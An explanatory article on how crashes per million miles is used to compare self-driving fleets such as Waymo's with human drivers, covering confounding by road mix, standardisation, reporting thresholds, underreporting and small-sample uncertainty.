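# Crashes per million miles as a safety measure for self-driving vehicles: how the mix of miles distorts it and how to adjust

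## What crashes per million miles measures and how the mix of miles distorts it

Crashes per million miles is a measure of road safety. It divides the number of crashes that a group of vehicles has had by the distance those vehicles have driven, in millions of miles, so that a fleet of a few thousand cars becomes comparable with a city full of drivers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several US cities, and the measure has become the usual way to ask whether they crash less than people do. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, counted nearly 20 studies from the past decade that set self-driving vehicles against a benchmark. All of them divided by miles. (The authors work for Waymo, the largest source of data in this field and an interested party in it.)

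Crashes per million miles counts a mile on a quiet freeway the same as a mile through a crowded city centre, although drivers crash much more often per mile in the city centre. If a self-driving fleet and the human drivers around it do different kinds of driving, part of the gap between their crash rates comes from the roads they use. That part can be large enough to give the worse driver the lower crash rate.

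### The terms of the comparison

An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Driver assistance, also called Level 2, only steers and controls speed, and a human supervises at all times. A system's operating domain is the conditions in which it may drive (roads, areas, hours, speeds, weather). Driverless miles are miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo reports 271.3 million of them up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calls them rider-only miles, though the cars often have nobody aboard.

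Miles are the usual measure of exposure, meaning the amount of driving that could have led to a crash. The numerator can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but there are two vehicles involved in a crash, or one per 100 miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles' collisions, so the human figure used for comparison must count vehicles too. This gives the crash involvement rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles driven.

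The human benchmark is the crash involvement rate of the human drivers a fleet is compared with. Dividing the fleet's rate by the benchmark gives the rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.32 means the fleet's rate is 68% lower, and 1.2 means it is 20% higher.

Some companies and commentators report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two measures are mathematically equivalent, but miles per crash can mislead readers about how much safer a system is. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities, illustrates this with two systems. One travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50%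 fewer. The checklist therefore recommends crashes per mile.

These ratios also appear outside academic journals. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put Waymo's ratio at 0.32. The same month, Axios (*Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026) and the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, 2026) repeated the figure. Colorado's transport department reposted the association's statement (CDOT, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

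Both supporters and opponents of robotaxis cite such numbers to politicians deciding whether to allow them. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026), an opinion piece, uses a related measure, Waymo's record of insurance claims, to argue against officials who oppose the cars. Insurers can use the rates more directly, to set premiums. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers how to price liability insurance for a self-driving fleet when its operating domain changes.

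### Two roads and two wrong answers

Dividing crashes by miles driven adjusts for a growing fleet having more crashes simply because it drives more, but not for where it drives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that in Waymo's early comparisons, a mileage denominator improves on raw counts, but the result still depends on how the researchers built the benchmark, on geography and on the operating domain.

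An invented example with only two kinds of road shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on streets, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles.

Suppose a fleet's crash rate is 20% higher than the human rate on both freeways (1.2) and streets (4.8). If 90% of its miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.56. The human overall rate is 2.5, so the rate ratio is 0.62 and the fleet looks 38% safer.

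The mix of miles can also make a safer service look worse. A robotaxi service that drives only on surface streets, and crashes 25% less often there than human drivers do, has a rate of 3.0 crashes per million miles. That is 20% higher than the human rate of 2.5 across all roads.

| | Freeway rate | Street rate | Share of miles on freeways | Overall rate | Ratio to human 2.5 | True ratio on each road |
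|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freeway-heavy fleet | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Street-only fleet | none | 3.0 | 0% | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.75 |

Road type is a confounder here because it affects crash risk and also differs between the fleet's miles and the human miles. Both conditions must hold for it to distort the comparison. If the freeway-heavy fleet had split its miles evenly, as people do, it would have scored 3.0 and the plain ratio would have been the correct 1.2. Its score would then have matched that of the street-only fleet, even though the street-only fleet drives better. A freeway share below 90% can also mislead. With these numbers, the freeway-heavy fleet starts to look better than people, despite driving worse, once about 64% of its miles are on freeways.

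A confounder can distort a comparison more when it strongly affects risk and when exposure to it differs widely between the groups. In the example, a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would have a crash rate between 0.4 times the overall human rate, if it drove only on freeways, and 1.6 times that rate, if it drove only on streets. A freeway-only fleet could therefore crash almost two and a half times as often per mile as human drivers on freeways and still have a lower crash rate than the human average.

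Real driving involves many such factors. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), also Waymo employees, say in *Dynamic Benchmarks* that a comparison should match elements of the operating domain such as vehicle body type, road type, weather, traffic density, time of day, season and location. Comparisons with national averages match almost none of these, yet Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found researchers using ready-made national statistics to judge fleets that operate in a few parts of a few cities.

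### Standardisation

For the street-only fleet, we can exclude human freeway miles and crashes. Comparing 3.0 with 4.0 then gives the correct ratio of 0.75. The freeway-heavy fleet drives on both types of road, so neither can be excluded. In their checklist, Scanlon and colleagues suggest calculating how many crashes people would have had if they had driven the fleet's mix of roads. This method, called standardisation, reweights human crash rates to match the fleet's own miles.

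The method begins by cutting all driving into slices, such as freeway and street, or one grid square of a city and the next. Within each slice, human crashes divided by human miles give a human rate. The standardised benchmark is the average of those rates, weighted by the fleet's miles. In the form that Chen and colleagues give it:

**Standardised benchmark = Σ (fleet miles in slice × human crash rate in slice) ÷ total fleet miles**

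where Σ means "add up over all the slices". For the freeway-heavy fleet this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The fleet's own rate was 1.56, and 1.56 ÷ 1.3 = 1.2. The 20% deficit is back.

The same comparison can be made in crashes instead of rates. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would drive 90 million on freeways and 10 million on streets. People would have 90 crashes on the freeway miles and 40 on the street miles, or 130 in all, while the fleet would have 156. Waymo calculates how many crashes it has avoided in the same way. Its benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 3.77 per million miles, reweighted by location and raised to allow for crashes that people never report. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 1,023 crashes. Waymo had about 182, which gives the "841 fewer" it advertises.

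The calculation also shows how much the mix of roads distorted the ratio. The plain ratio of 0.62 is the true ratio of 1.2 multiplied by a factor of 0.52, which is the standardised benchmark divided by the ordinary one (1.3 ÷ 2.5). For the street-only fleet the same factor is 1.6. Chen and colleagues computed it for Waymo's real miles by dividing three counties into grid squares, and got values between 0.93 and 1.47 depending on the county and the severity of crash. Most were above 1, so the correction usually makes Waymo look safer. Because Waymo's own staff devised the correction, that is a reason to check the inputs, and outsiders can do so because Waymo publishes its mileage by grid square.

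The formula uses human crashes, human miles and fleet miles for every slice, but only a total for the fleet's crashes. If the overall human rate is known, each slice's share of human miles can replace the mile counts. In the example, freeways contribute 0.5 and streets 2.0 to the human rate of 2.5. The fleet's share of miles is 1.8 times the human share on freeways and 0.2 times on streets, so the result is again 0.5 × 1.8 + 2.0 × 0.2 = 1.3. Shares are useful because traffic data often give a better idea of how driving is divided among roads than of the total miles driven.

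The method corrects only for differences between slices, not within them. If the fleet in the example kept to the quietest streets, 4.0 would be too high a benchmark for its street miles, and the formula would not show it. Chen and colleagues warn that coarse slices can hide the effect the analyst wants to measure, but finer slices soon have too little data. Two road types, eight three-hour blocks, seven days and three kinds of weather make 336 slices, and each needs its own human mileage.

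The other limit is that the standardised ratio depends on the fleet's own mix of miles, unless the fleet is equally good or bad in every slice, as in the examples so far. Suppose a system has half the human crash rate on freeways and one and a half times the human rate on streets. With 90% of its miles on freeways, it has 1.05 crashes per million miles against a standardised human rate of 1.3, a ratio of 0.81. If the same software drives half its miles on streets, the ratio becomes 1.3. Both ratios are correct, although the software drives no differently. An insurer that used the first ratio to price cover for the second mix would lose money.

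### Why the mileage is the hard part

Crash data mostly include the necessary detail. Police reports in the United States typically record the hour, light, weather and road surface condition, along with the place. Mileage data rarely include these details because drivers don't report uneventful miles. Authorities instead rely on traffic counts, which they turn into averages. The federal road database that Chen and colleagues used gives average daily traffic for a stretch of road over a whole year, with no breakdown by hour, day of the week or month. They found no data on human mileage in severe weather.

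Crash counts can mislead without the matching miles. In the insurance institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars handle darkness badly, but it could just as well mean that they drive a larger share of their miles in the dark. If that share were 60%, Waymo's crash rate would be lower in the dark than at other times. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by light condition for either group, so they rightly did not treat the percentages as relative risk.

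Operators know where and when their cars have driven, almost to the second, but US law does not require them to disclose it. The Standing General Order (SGO), the 2021 federal order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving to the road safety agency NHTSA, does not require them to report mileage. Waymo publishes mileage voluntarily, but even its figures require some estimation when an analyst wants the total for a particular period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* interpolates between the company's published milestones and estimates roughly 116 million driverless miles in four cities. For the same number of reported incidents, the rate is 6.3 per million miles if the total is 100 million miles and 4.8 if it is 130 million.

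### Small counts

Chance is a separate problem from the mix of miles, and it is worst in a new city. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles in Austin. The insurance institute's researchers found two crashes there serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. That is 3.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.48 for Austin's human drivers.

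The usual tool for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events are independent and their long-run average is known. A 95% Poisson interval works backwards from the count to the averages that could plausibly have produced it. The lower end, 0.24, is the average that would yield two or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end, 7.2, is the average that would yield two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 0.555 million miles gives a range of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo uses the same method for the error bars on its own crash rates.

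The Austin record was compatible with a fleet that crashed anywhere from about an eighth as often as local drivers to nearly four times as often. At the human rate, 0.555 million miles would have produced only 1.9 crashes, and because crashes are counted in whole numbers, a single one changes the comparison a lot. One crash fewer would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate in Austin, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

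Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) and AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* still put the Austin exception in the headline and the small sample in the text. The reported size of this non-finding also varies slightly. The study's text gives Waymo's Austin crash rate as 3% higher than the human rate, while the IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives 4%. The unrounded figure is 3.6%, and dividing the rounded rates gives 3.4%.

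As a rule of thumb, the relative standard error of a count is one divided by its square root. It is about 70% for two crashes and about 12% for 64, the total across the four cities in the institute's study. The study's overall ratio of 0.32 therefore has a fairly narrow 95% interval, from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's driverless mileage in Austin has since grown 38-fold, reaching 21 million miles by June 2026, and its rate of injury crashes there is 84% below the human benchmark, according to the company's own figures.

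Driving more miles does not remove confounding. After 100 million miles, the hypothetical freeway-heavy fleet would have 156 crashes and a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 1.8 crashes per million miles. That whole interval lies below the human average of 2.5, even though the fleet's crash rate is 20% higher than that of human drivers on every road it uses.

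## Counting the same crashes for the fleet and for human drivers

Standardisation doesn't correct for differences in which events count as crashes. If an operator reports every scraped bumper and the human data include only police-reported crashes, the mismatch is present in every slice of the data, so reweighting the slices doesn't remove it. Reweighting by location changed Waymo's benchmarks by less than 50%, whereas counting the wrong crashes can change the ratio of fleet to human crash rates fourfold. Both datasets therefore need to count the same kinds of crashes before it is worth adjusting for the mix of miles.

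### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles. Waymo quotes these counts from another paper by its staff, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles.

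The right benchmark for a fleet is the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would look nearly 80% worse. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list the number of crashes but not the number of vehicles involved. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, divides 6.7 million crashes by 3.2 trillion miles to get a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. The arithmetic is correct, but the result counts crashes instead of vehicles.

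The same error seems to have entered the work of Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article in a trucking magazine, reports Cummings's rates as 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers on non-interstate roads and about 1,000 for Waymo. That is 2.24 against 10 per million, a ratio of 4.5. The national benchmark for passenger vehicles on surface streets is 4.10 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, and dividing that by 1.8 vehicles per crash gives 2.3. The human figure of 2.24 is therefore very probably a count of crashes. With 4.10 in its place, the ratio falls from 4.5 to 2.4. (Cummings put little weight on the rates and went on to study what caused the crashes.)

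A count of vehicles still needs a rule for which ones to include. Police data treat a parked car as a fixed object and leave out any vehicle that nothing touched. A robotaxi waiting at the kerb for its next trip still has its software running, so its operator must report a crash if somebody backs into it. Waymo's researchers drop such cases when the car is in park and in a proper space. In the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, this cut the count for Phoenix and San Francisco from 72 to 62. They also dropped two crashes that a robotaxi may have helped cause without touching anyone. Police data leave out human-driven vehicles in the same position, so the comparison stays fair, but it misses that kind of harm on both sides.

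### What the federal order counts

For its first four years, the Standing General Order required operators to report any crash on a public road that caused injury, death or property damage, however minor, if the self-driving system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot could count. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, although the threshold in Arizona was $300.

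Many of the crashes reported under the order were therefore very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. An impact like that usually leaves dents and scratches.

An amendment to the federal reporting order, effective 16 June 2025, set minimum damage thresholds close to those for police reports. Raw reports per mile can therefore fall after that date even if the cars drive no better. The amendment also did not make reporting equal for fleets and human drivers. IIHS points out that a light knock can break an expensive sensor and so exceed the threshold, and that a company risks more by breaking a federal order than a driver does by keeping quiet to protect an insurance premium.

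A 2024 conference paper by Cummings had the threshold problem. It compared all of Waymo's reported crashes in California with a national rate of police-reported crashes, and concluded that Waymo crashed about four times as often as people. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reproduced the gap by dividing Cummings's San Francisco figure for Waymo, 16.5 per million miles, by the national benchmark of 4.10. They criticized the comparison over reporting thresholds and unreported human crashes, but did not mention the confusion of crashes with vehicles.

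To correct this, they kept only the Waymo crashes for which the police had said they would file a report, and compared these with police-reported crashes in the same city. In San Francisco, Waymo then had 1.7 crashes per million miles against 5.86 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.29 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.95). The fourfold excess had become a 71% reduction, although it was based on only three crashes. Across all locations, Waymo had 15 such crashes in 7.14 million miles, or 2.1 per million against 4.68 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.45 (0.23 to 0.78).

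### Crashes that people never report

People often fail to report crashes even when the law requires it. In a 2023 report for NHTSA on the cost of crashes, Blincoe and colleagues combined police data, insurance claims and a national telephone survey. They estimated that people don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police. Robotaxi operators miss very few crashes because their cars have cameras on every side and the law requires them to report.

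If 32 of every 100 injury crashes go unreported, police files contain 68, and dividing that count by 0.68 restores the 100. (Multiplying by 1.32 gives only 90.) This correction raises the human benchmark by 47% and lowers the rate ratio by 32%. In the comparison by Kusano and colleagues, it raised the human injury benchmark from 1.91 to 2.80 crashed vehicles per million miles and lowered the ratio from 0.29 to 0.20.

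The correction for underreporting also accounts for a good part of the reduction Waymo currently reports. Without it, the company's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. About 327 of the "841 fewer" injury crashes come from the correction. Waymo's rate would still be lower without it, at about a quarter of the human rate.

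The correction is uncertain. It applies a national estimate to a few cities, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting probably varies by location and that it has no confidence interval for the figure. California requires police forces to send only injury crashes to the state database, so minor crashes are scarcer in its records than in Arizona's. The uncertainty is much greater for property damage. The correction assumes that 60% of these crashes go unreported, which multiplies the police count by 2.5. An earlier study that recorded ordinary drivers with in-car cameras put the unreported share at 84%, which would multiply the count by more than six.

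Kusano and colleagues tried several benchmarks for minor crashes. Each row below compares human drivers with the same Waymo fleet in San Francisco.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported under the order | Police-reported, national | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| All reported under the order | Any damage, estimated from police reports | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
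| Without impacts under 1 mph | Any damage, estimated from police reports | 8.0 | 10.5 | 0.76 |
| All reported, including parked cars | Any contact, recorded by sensors in ride-hail cars | 19.4 | 64.9 | 0.30 |
| Police-reported | Police-reported, San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.86 | 0.29 |

The two human estimates for minor crashes in San Francisco, 10.5 and 64.9, differ sixfold. University of Michigan researchers obtained the higher one from cars fitted with sensors and used mostly for ride-hailing. It includes some kerb strikes that caused no damage, so it is probably too high for this purpose. The lower one is probably too low because California's records have gaps. Kusano and colleagues concluded that they could not reach a firm finding on property-damage crashes. That is a fair reading of their results, and it did not favour their employer.

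The ratio of 4.5 in the Land Line article shrinks again on the same basis. The national estimate for crashes with any damage is about 9 crashed vehicles per million miles, so Waymo's rate of about 10 is roughly 1.1 times the human rate. Differences in units, reporting thresholds and unreported crashes explain nearly all of the original gap.

### The insurance institute's study

Analysts can also leave the human figures unadjusted and count only the fleet crashes that a person would have reported. Teoh and colleagues did this for the insurance institute. Their study does not depend on an estimate of underreporting, and it comes from outside Waymo, although the mileage figures are Waymo's and the operators wrote the crash descriptions.

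The researchers started with 1,692 records filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates because companies filed updates as new records, General Motors filed again for each crash of its subsidiary Cruise, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers did the same for Waymo. Removing the repeats left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes (being hit by the arm of a parking gate, for example). They also excluded two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

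For each of these, the three researchers read the description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to ignore the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known brand. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both as reportable, which came to 22% of the total. The share was 72% for side-on "T-bone" crashes and 7% for reversing crashes, roughly as one would expect from a sensible test of severity.

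Of the 159 that passed, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven 50 million miles, so the rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both rates exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives the study's ratio of 0.32.

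The 95% interval around that ratio, 0.25 to 0.40, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the researchers misjudged the descriptions. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved Waymo's driverless cars, and the researchers marked 25 of these "yes", 39 "maybe" and 308 "no". Counting only the "yes" cases would give a ratio of 0.12, and counting all 372 would give 1.8. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate at about 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308, or 45%. An error that large is hard to believe, but a smaller one could easily move the ratio outside the published interval.

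As a check, Teoh and colleagues searched the federal record of each incident for any mention of police involvement, such as an investigation or a police report. They found one for 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 16% of the "no" incidents. This decline suggests that they applied their test consistently. They also took the figures as a sign that they had counted too many crashes rather than too few, since the police apparently had no part in many of the incidents they counted.

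The second inference is weaker. The rejected group is large, so 16% of it is about 92 incidents. That brings the number with some police involvement to roughly 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their incidents involved the police, which would give a ratio of about 0.41. That is close to the 0.45 that Kusano and colleagues obtained from police reports in the first 7.1 million miles. The 0.41 may overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers, because an officer might stop for a stranded robotaxi but drive past two people exchanging insurance details.

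*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) repeated the exercise with a language model that applied a written version of the reasonable-person test to each description. The model classified 26.8% of the institute's incidents as meeting the test, compared with 21.6% for the researchers. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, the ratio would be about 0.39.

Jang also found that operators leave things out of the descriptions, which weakens any method that relies on them. Among incidents where another field of the same federal record named a police agency, the model rated 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. The same happened with 18% of airbag crashes. The institute's researchers avoided the airbag problem by checking the separate field, but they acknowledge that reading every description by hand becomes impossible as fleets grow.

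### Tow trucks and empty cars

Whether a vehicle was towed is mostly a good, objective measure of crash severity for human drivers, because people rarely pay to tow a car that still runs. A robotaxi operator, however, may tow a car that has only a cracked sensor cover or that cannot restart its software. In the federal files, Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was towed. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it.

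The crash count depends heavily on which tows are included. Between 2021 and 2024, 243 of 828 incidents involved a visible injury or worse, an airbag deployment or a tow of any vehicle. The number falls to 119 if only tows of the other party's vehicle count. When all tows count, reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of the automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When only the other party's tows count, no reversing crashes remain. Kusano and colleagues left tow-aways out of their comparison for this reason, while the institute's researchers considered why each car needed towing.

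Empty cars can lower the count of injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to a passenger or a charging depot may have nobody, so the same collision can count as an injury crash for one and not for the other. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were empty. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that injured no one, compared with 55% of the occupied ones.

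Jang estimated how much occupancy matters across all operators. Among reasonably serious crashes, 65.6% of those with human-driven vehicles injured someone, compared with 28.1% of those with driverless vehicles, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. For driverless vehicles with people in them, the figure was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the difference in severity. The calculation includes only 80 occupied vehicles, and trips with passengers may follow different routes at different hours from empty trips. It also concerns the share of crashes that cause injury, so it does not mean that occupancy explains 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile.

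The effect on that reduction can still be estimated roughly. If the empty vehicles had carried people and injured someone as often as the occupied ones did, the number of injury crashes would have been about 1.6 times as high. That would raise the injury-crash ratio in Waymo's own figures from 0.18 to 0.28. Removing the underreporting correction as well would raise it to 0.41. This last step is harsh on Waymo, since people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported, but Waymo's rate would still be about 59% below the human rate.

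Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes. If empty cars explained most of the injury reduction, it should be clearly larger than the airbag reduction. Only the injury benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes, but without that correction the injury reduction is 74%, so the airbag result still supports Waymo's point. The comparison is not an exact test, because airbag crashes tend to be more violent and Waymo's advantage may depend on how violent the crash is.

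Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how well the software drives should adjust for them. For a city that wants to know how many people will get hurt, an empty car that injures nobody is a real benefit, unless empty trips add so much traffic that total crashes rise.

### Any injury, airbags or serious injury

Choosing which outcome to compare is mostly a trade-off between having enough crashes and counting them the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. These are Waymo's own results up to June 2026, with approximate crash counts. The expected crashes are the number human drivers would have over the same distance.

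| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected crashes | Reduction | Correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | Yes |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | No |
| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 288 | 95% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | No |

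Injury crashes are the most numerous, but the definition of an injury is unclear for minor cases. A sore neck may count in one report and go unmentioned in another. In the institute's study, 7 of Waymo's 64 crashes had an unknown injury level, a larger share than among human drivers. The published 81% reduction in injury crashes excludes crashes with unknown injury levels. Counting them all as injuries, for both Waymo and human drivers, would make the reduction 75%. When there are few crashes, reclassifying even one can noticeably change the result. In the first version of their paper, Kusano and colleagues reported three injury crashes in 7.14 million miles and an 85% reduction. The final version had four injury crashes and an 80% reduction.

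Airbag crashes are better defined, since an airbag either deploys or doesn't, and both federal and police records have a field for it. The count should cover every vehicle in the crash. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle, so the 95% reduction for Waymo's own airbags is weak evidence about the safety of the people its robotaxis collided with. No one has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. Without a correction for them, the human benchmark is probably slightly too low, which makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison.

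Crashes with serious injuries matter most and are hard to overlook, but Waymo has had only three. The 95% Poisson interval for that count is 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 crashes expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo identifies these crashes by requesting the police report and checking whether an officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. If the report has not arrived by publication, the company marks the case as unknown. A few late reports could therefore raise the count noticeably, although even six serious crashes would leave the rate about 90% below the benchmark.

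## Matching place and road type

Once the same crashes are counted for self-driving and human-driven vehicles, the comparison should also cover driving in the same places. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo measured how human risk differs among the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. For each area, they divided the number of passenger vehicles involved in fatal crashes in 2023 by the miles driven there. Memphis had the highest rate, 7.5 times that of Boston, which had the lowest.

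Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, a July 2026 post about the study, puts the gap at 8.4-fold on surface streets alone, meaning all roads except freeways. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A fleet that drove exactly like the local people would therefore look two-thirds safer than the national average in Boston and three times as dangerous in Memphis.

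Human crash rates also vary widely among the five areas where Waymo publishes results on its data hub. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and from 1.23 airbag crashes per million miles in Los Angeles to 2.77 in Atlanta. Some of this variation may arise because states differ in how they classify injuries and how completely they collect crash reports.

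A national benchmark can make a city fleet look safer or less safe than a local benchmark would. Most of the 50 urban areas have a lower fatal crash rate than the country as a whole, because small towns and rural areas have more fatal crashes per mile, so comparing a city fleet's fatal crash rate with the national average usually makes the fleet look too safe. For police-reported crashes on surface streets, the national benchmark would be too strict in San Francisco, where the human rate is 5.86 per million miles, compared with 4.10 nationally.

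### Freeways

Across the 50 areas, fatal crash rates on surface streets were 2.3 times those on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), another Waymo paper, compared the two kinds of road in five areas at several levels of crash severity. Injury crash rates were 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and fatal crash rates were 1.2 to 5.3 times as high. Freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists, and barriers separate the two directions of traffic.

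Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways for years, so a fair human benchmark for those years excludes freeway driving from both the crashes and the miles. In the invented example from the start, two million human miles, half of them on freeways, produce one freeway crash and four street crashes. The right benchmark for a street-only fleet is 4 ÷ 1 = 4.0 crashes per million miles. Removing only the freeway crash gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2.0, which makes the fleet's rate of 3.0 look 50% worse instead of 25% better. Removing only the freeway miles gives 5 ÷ 1 = 5.0, which makes the fleet look 40% better.

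In the insurance institute's data, 22% of human drivers' crash involvements happened on interstates and freeways. If Teoh and colleagues had removed the miles driven on those roads but not the crashes, the human rate would have been about 5.2 per million miles instead of 4.06, and the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate would have been 0.25 instead of 0.32.

Official mileage tables usually separate freeways from other roads, but crash records often do not. Where the road type was missing, Teoh and colleagues inferred it from the road's name, treating names beginning with "I-" or "SR-", for example, as likely freeways, and used satellite images as a guide. The name alone is not always enough, because a road such as US Route 101 is a freeway along some stretches and an ordinary street along others. For these roads, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues also checked the coordinates of each crash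 and counted it as a freeway crash only if it was within about 400 metres of a known freeway. Misclassifying a street crash as a freeway crash makes the street benchmark too low, because the crash is left out of the street count while the miles driven on that street are still included.

Waymo's driverless cars now also drive on freeways. Waymo describes this mileage as limited and compares its results with surface streets only, but its hub does not state whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. If they do, the benchmark is somewhat too high. If 10% of the miles were on freeways, the correct injury benchmark would be 4% to 6% lower, and the reported 82% reduction would be about 81%. If half were on freeways, the reduction would be between 74% and 77%.

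Standardisation solves this once an operator publishes its street and freeway mileage separately. In Phoenix, human drivers have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on freeways, and Waymo's benchmark for surface streets is 1.95. A fleet that drove 80 million street miles and 20 million freeway miles there should be compared with 156 + 14 = 170 expected crashes. Applying the street benchmark to all 100 million miles would give 195.

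A good record on streets may not carry over to freeways, because the crashes differ. Front-to-rear collisions make up 45% to 53% of police-reported freeway crashes, while collisions with crossing traffic are very rare. Waymo's advantage is also smallest in front-to-rear crashes. On the hub, its injury crashes of this type are 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% below for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's overall advantage could therefore shrink on freeways, although rear-end crashes at traffic lights are weak evidence about those at 65 mph.

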